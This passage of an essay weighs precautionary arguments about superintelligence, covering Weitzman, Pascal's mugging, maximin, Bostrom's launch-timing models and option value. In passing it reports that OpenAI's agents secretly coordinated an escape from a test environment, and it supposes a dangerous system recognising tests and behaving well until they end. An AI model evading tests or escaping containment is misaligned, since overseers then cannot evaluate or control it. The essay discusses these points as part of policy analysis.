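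The result depends on both the fat tail and a utility function with no lower bound. On the bounded scale from the 1-10-0 example, extinction lowers utility by exactly 1, so a 1% chance of it lowers expected utility by only 0.01, and the result no longer holds.

William Nordhaus, who estimated how little innovators earn from their inventions, thought Weitzman had exaggerated the danger. He replied that such a catastrophe would happen only if the climate were improbably sensitive, the damage improbably severe, and governments improbably slow to react to warning signs. He also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety", since climate change is only one of many conceivable disasters. Infinite stakes might even justify starting wars to prevent barely visible threats in the far future.

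Weitzman answered with an example about fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that full cover is unnecessary because such houses rarely burn down, and another, equally credible, says it is essential. The homeowner shouldn't choose between them at random. Rendall adds figures to the example. Suppose the insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000, and the advisers put the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A homeowner who gives the first adviser a 60% chance of being right should value the cover at about $230 a year and buy it, even though it would be worth only $50 on that adviser's estimate. This is a good argument for taking pessimists seriously, and it doesn't rely on infinite values.

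The same mathematics can favour recklessness. If the possible gains from a technology triple at each step while their probability only halves, the expected gain is infinite, and any finite sacrifice is worth making for a chance at it. If both the gains and the losses behave this way, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Weitzman's result favours caution because the utility functions economists commonly use have an upper bound but no lower bound, so the asymmetry is present before any evidence about the climate is considered.

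Taleb and colleagues face a similar problem because they count harm by how long it lasts. If extinction is infinitely bad because it lasts for ever, then a permanent improvement, such as eradicating a disease, should be infinitely good.

### The argument applied to AI

Superintelligence seems to fit their description of a systemic risk better than nuclear power does. People can copy software around the world in minutes, and oceans and mountain ranges don't slow its spread. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

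Several legal scholars have used precautionary reasoning to call for regulation. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary approach. In reply to critics who say that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event such as extinction by AI, Tokson thinks people can estimate the probability of each of three steps toward it, because each has precedents. Machines have surpassed humans at particular tasks, AI systems have pursued the wrong goals, and more capable species have wiped out less capable ones. Multiplying the three probabilities then gives the overall risk.

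But small disagreements about the probability of each part lead to a large disagreement about the overall risk. Someone who puts each of the three probabilities at 50% gets a risk of 12.5%, while someone who puts each at 20% gets 0.8%. Tokson's main point still holds, since even 0.8% would be an alarming chance of extinction.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to act on the risk from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They accept that scientists disagree about the size of the risk, but say this can't excuse doing nothing. If courts agreed, governments would have a legal basis for regulating dangerous AI without first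 negotiating a new treaty. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and a duty to reduce a risk doesn't amount to a duty to ban whatever causes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) differs because they think disaster is likely, not just possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, makes the same case in *The Problem* (2024). *The Problem* says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

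MIRI argues that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human within three days. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, because developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. A system with the wrong goals and superhuman ability in science and war would be able to kill everyone.

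At such odds, nobody needs the precautionary argument to reject the bet. The argument matters more to people who think MIRI is probably wrong but still give it, say, a 5% chance of being right.

The two arguments do overlap on learning from mistakes. Taleb and colleagues point out that people can learn how to improve from a local failure but not from a global one. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think engineers would get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

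### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

If ruin is infinitely bad and every choice, including doing nothing, has some chance of causing it, then every choice has infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues reply that crossing the road can't cause human extinction, so their rule doesn't apply to it. They also say that the danger from any one small disturbance is practically zero, because the planet has survived trillions of them.

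This is sensible, but it makes probabilities matter again. Treating the loss as infinite was supposed to make them irrelevant, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

Philosophers know the problem from Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should try to believe in God because the reward would be infinite. Rendall cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who points out that someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger might still end up believing, so going for the hamburger also has infinite expected value. Similarly, burning as much fossil fuel as possible might cause a catastrophe, but cutting emissions could conceivably lead to a depression, military dictatorships and nuclear war. If the stakes are infinite, both policies are infinitely bad, even though one is far more likely to end in disaster.

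Rendall's solution is to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*) gives a definite threshold for acceptable risk. If extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, the threshold is about 0.1%. If it would be a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. These limits are strict, but they still let people compare one danger with another.

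Enormous finite stakes lead to a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Someone who simply maximised expected value would have to pay.

A bounded utility scale solves this, because the loss from any threat can't exceed the scale's range. Another solution is to ignore threats below some minimum probability, but people could evade that rule by dividing a large risk into small ones. If the cut-off were two in a million, managers could approve a project with a 1% chance of ruin by splitting it into 10,000 steps, each with a risk of one in a million.

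It may be better to ask whether a threat has a mechanism that experts can examine. Rendall thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million. Physicists could calculate whether the reaction would spread, but nobody can investigate the mugger's claim to have magic powers.

The mugging objection doesn't apply to the AI researchers who put the risk at 10% or 50%, because they aren't asking anyone to act on a tiny probability. It does apply to anyone who says a non-zero risk of extinction settles the matter. Druzin and colleagues come close to this when they infer a legal duty from the size of the possible harm and a risk that experts agree is "non-zero".

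### The risks of being careful

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precautions carry risks too. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, he suspects that supporters of precaution pay too little attention to the benefits they give up because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. He also thinks many of them trust whatever is natural, though some natural things, such as tobacco, kill people.

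In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein considers a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with serious dangers that are very likely. If it spends all it can on preventing one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a danger with a 90% chance of happening. He adds that eliminating the worst risks of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

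Supporters of modified crops make a similar point about golden rice, engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency in poor countries. Taleb and colleagues answer that there are other ways to provide vitamins, and compare the argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Their reply is fair if a safer remedy works equally well and reaches people. If it doesn't, some children will go blind or die for lack of the rice, although this would not threaten humanity's survival.

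The reply is much weaker when caution could also end in ruin. A pause in AI development might let a more reckless country build superintelligence first, or leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic. A rule against risking ruin can't settle the choice between two options that both risk it, so people have to judge which is more dangerous. Bostrom's point that everyone now alive will die anyway is a more general version of this objection.

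Rendall accepts this but says the dangers rarely cancel out exactly. Scientists have good reasons to think that high emissions are more dangerous than low ones, even though either could conceivably lead to disaster. People who favour restraint make the same argument about superintelligence, though the evidence about AI is more disputed.

Critics also reject the biology behind the case against modified crops. Genetic engineers usually add a few known genes, while conventional breeders mix thousands at a time and sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

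Taleb and colleagues had already argued that such expertise was irrelevant, since nobody needs to be a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette. They also said that people would need a very long record to rule out a rare but global disaster. But calculating the odds at roulette still requires knowing how many slots the wheel has. Whether an engineered gene can cause a worldwide collapse is a question about biology that probability theory can't answer. Likewise, computer scientists will have to help decide whether an AI could escape human control.

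### Gardiner's narrower principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when extreme caution is reasonable, using the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, it makes sense to choose the second.

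Maximin is a poor rule in general, because it would give up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse loss. Gardiner therefore applies it only under conditions borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about the gains they would give up, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies, partly because the world can afford to stabilise emissions.

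Not everyone agrees that these conditions capture what precaution means. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices borrowed from navigation fits people's intuitions better than any single principle. Sunstein makes the more practical objection that the principle is trivial if people care little about what they would lose by taking precautions, because of course they should avoid a catastrophe when they give up almost nothing to do so.

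Superintelligence clearly meets the condition that the worst outcome be unacceptable. The threat is also realistic enough to qualify, because many leading researchers take it seriously and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment.

It is harder to say whether the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But a rough range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. A range of 10% to 50% settles the 1-10-0 bet on the linear and square-root scales, though not on the bounded one.

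If people can't narrow the range at all, they need a rule that doesn't use probabilities, and the answer can depend on which rule they choose. Under maximin, people should decline the bet on every scale, because extinction is worse than the present. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the minimax regret rule, under which people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. On the linear scale, holding back when superintelligence would have been safe misses a gain of 9, while going ahead and causing a catastrophe loses 1, so the rule favours going ahead. On the bounded scale, the missed gain is only 0.82 and the loss is still 1, so the rule favours holding back.

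The condition that people care little about the gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Most supporters of speed and many supporters of restraint care a great deal about the gains. The condition is easier to meet if restraint only postpones superintelligence, or if less powerful AI can provide many of the same benefits. Sunstein would relax it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and the gains given up aren't extremely large. When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he supports strong precautions, including against AI, and accepts that some of them may prove unnecessary.

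Even then, maximin favours restraint only if the worst case under restraint is better than extinction. It may not be if a rival builds superintelligence anyway. Rawls's reasoning also requires that the guaranteed outcome be acceptable. For a healthy person in a rich country, life without superintelligence may be good enough, but someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has no acceptable outcome guaranteed.

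## The argument that waiting costs lives too

Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, with ageing as the main disease. Without an operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up over the months. Surgery is far more dangerous on the day, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years in better health.

The patient also has to choose when to have the operation. Surgeons may get better at it, but the patient may die waiting. Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about this choice, and its answers change a good deal with the assumptions.

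### Years of life gained and lost

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, people would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average.

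The threshold of about 97% for an immediate launch is 1 − 40/1400. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is in each case. Someone with a constant death rate *m* lives for another 1/*m* years on average, so launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone is better when

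*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

| Average years left after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A better quality of life changes the threshold a lot when people gain only a few extra years, but very little when they gain over a thousand.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

These thresholds apply only if people must launch now or never. Bostrom next supposes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting then saves some people from dying in the launch, but others die of ordinary causes before it happens.

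If launching now carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%. This raises the chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die each year (1/40), and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also reduces overall survival by about two percentage points. There is little reason to wait much longer.

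More exactly, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best waiting time is

*T* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The waiting times below come from Bostrom's paper, and the launch thresholds follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
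|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is nothing left to wait for. When it is slow, people die faster than the technology gets safer, so waiting achieves little. The longest waits come in between, and only when the initial risk is high. (The paper prints 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, but a reader noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

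### What a distant year of life is worth

The calculation so far counts a year of life the same whenever it comes. Bostrom then applies a discount rate of 3% a year, at which years more than a century away count for almost nothing. The 1,400 years expected from success are now worth about 33 years, and the 40 years expected at present about 18. This lowers the value of success from 35 times that of the present to 1.8 times, and the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%.

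If life after a successful launch is twice as good as now, the threshold partly recovers, to 72%. Discounting can then favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 6.7 when life becomes twice as good. When life is no better afterwards, the same change lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 11.3.

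People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom therefore uses the utility function *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is now the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and γ is the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how fast extra years lose value. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics.

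That is mild caution. Doubling *x* multiplies utility by 2^0.74, or about 1.67, so someone with this γ would refuse the coin toss but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. In the economist Charles Jones's own model of AI and extinction, the answer depends heavily on how fast extra benefits lose value.

In the next table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

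| Added assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom says that such refinements don't overturn the basic result, and most of the waits are short compared with an indefinite ban. But in the last column the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to four years, so people who agree about the danger could reasonably disagree about whether to wait at all.

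At least one leading researcher holds the view behind the 50% columns. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. If all those disasters would kill everyone, and safety work could cut the risk by 10% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is also to wait, for 8.4 years. But launching then would still carry a 21% chance of killing everyone alive at the time, and few supporters of a pause would call that ready.

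### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety researchers can't yet study the system that worries them most. Bostrom expects them to learn much faster once it exists, because they could study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. He therefore divides the time before launch into a first phase, which lasts until developers can deploy superintelligence, and a second, in which they could deploy it but choose to wait.

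In his examples, safety work during the second phase cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and then 25% for a year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. In the 5% case, if the system existed today with a 50% risk, the best choice would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch with the risk down to about 26%.

That pause is exactly as long as the two periods of fast progress combined. Other common answers are 3.6 months and 6.3 years, which are also when Bostrom assumes progress slows. The model gives a good reason to stop waiting when learning slows, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen.

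If developers can also change the length of the first phase, they should often shorten it. Suppose the system is five years away, its risk is 50%, and safety work in the meantime would lower that risk by 5% a year. Five years of this work would remove less than a quarter of the risk, while 1.3 years of work with the finished system would remove almost half. The best plan would then be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching. With a starting risk of 80%, the best plan in the model is to keep the five years and add a pause of 2.2 years.

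Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires developers to stop when stopping is hardest. He notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so none could pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead. If they hurried through the first phase and then failed to pause, they would launch at a risk of 50%, when five more years of ordinary safety work would have lowered it to 39%. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

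### Letting tests decide

Real developers wouldn't know the exact risk, so Bostrom considers a version in which the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, and developers revise their estimate of the risk after each result.

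The best launch date then depends on the results, so developers need a policy for what to do after each one. If the system existed today and progress later slowed to 5% a year, they would wait an average of 1.4 years before launching a system that started with a 1% risk and 8.9 years before launching one that started at 99%.

Compared with the best fixed date, testing in this example lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But good test results can also save lives by ending an unnecessary delay. If progress slows only to 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk.

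The benefits are small partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. In the model, the most dangerous systems fail most often, so the benefits would be smaller still if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers change their plans when the results are bad.

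### Who gains from haste

These waiting times are averages over everyone alive, but people's interests differ. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year. If we count only years of life, someone with a 20% chance of dying each year, and so about five years left, should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring. They lose almost nothing by waiting until they start to age, unless superintelligence would also make life much better.

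People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom finds that their people have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries. He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

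Prioritarian moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks such theories strengthen the case for speed, since the people with the most urgent need are the least able to wait for better odds. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier launch for their parents.

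A view of the good life that Bostrom calls the "full cup" would reverse much of this. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Success would then be worth less, and a risky launch would mainly threaten the young, who haven't had their 70 years yet. Bostrom accepts that, on this view, the best launch date would be significantly later.

He rejects it because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life remains precious after 80, even in poor health, but much weaker evidence about the value of an 800th year. The full cup view would still favour delay if the cup held 200 years instead of 70.

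People's opinions don't always follow these interests either. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts Bostrom among his biggest influences but calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom asks how long to wait. The researcher Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that in practice we should go faster. He is replying to longtermists, who think our effects on the far future matter most. Bostrom himself once argued that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk was worth more than saving billions of lives through faster progress, because humanity might one day number more than 10²³ people across many planets.

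Barnett objects that this argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed everyone would probably survive and could build a civilisation of its own. He would still regard that as a terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not as one that outweighs everything else. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a short delay now would affect the world in a billion years.

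This leaves a choice between lives that AI might end and lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Among people now alive, the ten-point reduction would prevent 800 million expected deaths and the one-point reduction 80 million. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would mean at most about 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and a ten-year delay about 620 million (Barnett says nearly a billion). On this count, each year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

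Barnett thinks a pause would fail that test. He considers extinction by AI very unlikely, and he argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. He sees current AI models improving in the same way and finds no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence. His argument is a serious one about ordinary faults, but it applies less to a failure that leaves nobody to make the repairs. OpenAI's agents also secretly coordinated their escape from a test environment, which is at least some evidence that apparent good behaviour can mislead.

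A reader who writes as titotal raised another difficulty in the comments on Barnett's essay. If society makes a technology safe by gaining experience with it, faster change leaves less time to adapt. Barnett's examples support using AI widely, but they don't show that its developers should hurry to build the next model.

### The cost of a year's delay

The figure of 0.8 percentage points also shows a problem in Bostrom's model, in which 2.5% of the world's people die each year, when the actual share is about 0.8%. An average of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5% only if people are equally likely to die at every age. Most deaths come in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

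With a death rate of 0.8% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the change lowers the risk at which to launch, under the simple formula, from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. The change doesn't affect the now-or-never threshold of 97%, but it considerably weakens the claim that most waits should be short.

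### How much depends on 1,400 years

Bostrom still uses similar figures in public. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reported his view that advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, and called the estimate theoretical. Using 1,200 years instead of 1,400 lowers the now-or-never threshold only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.7%.

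When readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted only to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, which some critics of AI had suggested it could not. He also pointed out that his fuller models don't always favour an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years. He is right, because at a 3% discount rate 1,400 years and a billion years are both worth about 33 years.

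It matters more whether everyone would get the treatment. If it reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would run the full risk of dying and gain no extra years, so most people would have good reason to refuse a gamble that the average would justify. Bostrom leaves out most questions about how countries and companies would share the benefits.

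The model also has no outcome worse than death. Some readers objected that a small group might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever, which could be worse than dying. Any real chance of that would lower the acceptable risk.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom deliberately counts only what happens to people already alive, so the loss of every later generation adds nothing to the harm of extinction in his analysis. This is the paper's largest omission, and it drew more criticism than any of his numbers when he released the paper in February 2026.

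Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He thinks most people care about what happens after their death, and that governments do too, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. In his view, leaving this concern out of a paper determines its conclusion before any calculations are done.

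Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future ages, and that government debts may even leave later generations worse off. He argued that his assumption is therefore closer to how societies decide than its opposite. But he called it only one possible caucus in a "moral parliament", meaning one of several moral views that should each have some say in the decision.

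The best wait is longer if people give even a little weight to future generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the simple model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers.

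To anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, those sacrifices are small compared with what would be at stake. The person-affecting view supports a quick launch only if we hold it in nearly pure form, or if safety work makes so little progress that waiting is useless.

### Whose operation it is

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that in Bostrom's analysis a planner decides on the operation by adding up years of life, without considering the patient's wishes. People may want their children to grow up, or the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand, and a count of quality-adjusted years leaves these wishes out.

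Bostrom replies that one can study the risks of surgery without claiming the right to order it. Such a calculation could inform whoever makes the decision. He adds that AI might help people understand their world, since most can't explain the devices they already use.

This is a fair defence of the analysis, but not of the analogy. One heart patient can accept surgery while another refuses, but a launch affects everyone at once, including the healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait. Bostrom shows that people's interests differ, and the more they differ, the less a single patient can represent them all.

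Another reader built an example from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the example, a launch is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, so the launch passes the simple test. Most people would call it mass murder, yet a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same average and is arguably worse, because it would probably end humanity.

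Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that holding a lottery to kill people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. The difference is less clear for the people who would launch the system, since they would knowingly impose the risk on everyone else.

### Medicine without superintelligence

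The surgery argument is weaker if a gentler treatment may soon arrive. Bostrom supposes that medicine alone brings everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If a system exists today with a 50% risk, and safety progress later slows to 5% a year, the best pause would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it would be 14.9 years.

Even before the treatment exists, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years if people became confident that within five years medicine would slow the decline of old age by 90%, since most of them could then expect to survive the delay.

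One reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow and that new treatments might cost too much to reach most of the world, but he gave no number. This remains a gap in the paper, because even a moderate chance of a breakthrough within 20 or 30 years would give young people a strong reason to wait.

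Several readers of Bostrom's paper pointed out that preserving the bodies or brains of people who die, in the hope of reviving them later, could also reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If half the people who died during a pause could later be revived, a year's delay would lead to half as many permanent deaths. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve enough of a person to allow revival, but almost nobody uses them, and he expects the social obstacles to remain large.

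In the comments on his essay, Barnett doubts that specialised AI could find the cures without the dangers of superintelligence. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to depend on other industries too, and concludes that only general-purpose AI, able to do most kinds of work, could speed up medicine enough. That range of abilities would also make the AI dangerous.

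Bostrom is more hopeful that AI short of superintelligence could speed up research on ageing. He sees this as a further reason to pause as late as possible, if at all, because medicine would then have its best tools. If people could somehow be made safe from both ageing and other catastrophes, he says, a much slower and more cautious approach would be better even if we considered only those now alive.

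## The argument for slowing down in order to learn

Bostrom's heart patient might also put off the operation because a test result is due next week. If the result could show that the operation would be fatal, most patients would want to see it first. Many people who favour restraint make a similar argument about superintelligence. They think we will know much more about the odds in a few years, and that we can't take the bet back once we make it.

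### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s while studying what to do with wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wilderness whose future value nobody knew. A government that leaves it alone can still allow building next year, but one that allows building now can't restore the wilderness if people turn out to value it more than expected. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

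Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. If a firm can't undo its spending on a new factory, it shouldn't build as soon as the expected profit exceeds the cost, because building would give up the chance to wait for news.

Suppose a developer can release a technology that nobody can withdraw afterwards. It has an 80% chance of being good, worth +10, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −30. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a developer who had to choose now or never should release it.

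Now suppose the developer can wait one period and learn the truth. A good technology is then worth only 9, because people have gone without it for a while. The developer releases it if it is good and drops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 0.8 but avoids an expected loss of 6.

(As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes, economists have wondered how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the earlier idea. In this example, Arrow and Fisher's value is the 6 that the information is worth, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the 5.2 left after subtracting the cost of the delay.)

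Being able to wait and learn greatly lowers the risk worth taking. If the choice is now or never, and release gains 10 when the technology is good and loses 30 when it is bad, the highest acceptable chance that it is bad is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If the developer can wait and learn, releasing now gains only 1 over waiting when the technology is good but still loses 30 when it is bad, so the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 30), or about 3%.

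The value of waiting doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcome is. If the loss were 300 instead of 30, releasing now would be worth −52, but waiting would still be worth 7.2. A developer who is sure to learn the truth in time can therefore avoid most of the arguments about infinite losses.

Waiting also has a convex payoff, because the developer keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's analysis of when companies should adopt AI, shows that more uncertainty about future AI makes waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of committing now. Taleb's argument for tinkering can therefore also support delay, if the tinkerer would have to commit to the result.

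### When waiting teaches little or never ends

All of this assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose it does so only with probability *r*, and that otherwise the developer still goes ahead. Releasing late without knowing the truth is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, so waiting is worth 1.2 + 6*r*. Waiting is better than releasing now if *r* is above about 13%. The weak safety tests in Bostrom's model are an example of a low *r*.

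A temporary delay may also become permanent. Governments might keep a technology banned even after scientists showed that it was safe, or a developer might run out of money. If this happens with probability *q*, and people otherwise learn the truth, waiting is worth 7.2(1 − *q*). Waiting is still the better choice if *q* is below about 72%.

A delay can have both problems at once:

| Chance that the truth emerges (*r*) | Value of waiting if the delay always ends | Waiting is better if the chance of permanent refusal (*q*) is below |
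|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.0 | 0% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 26% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 52% |
| 100% | 7.2 | 72% |

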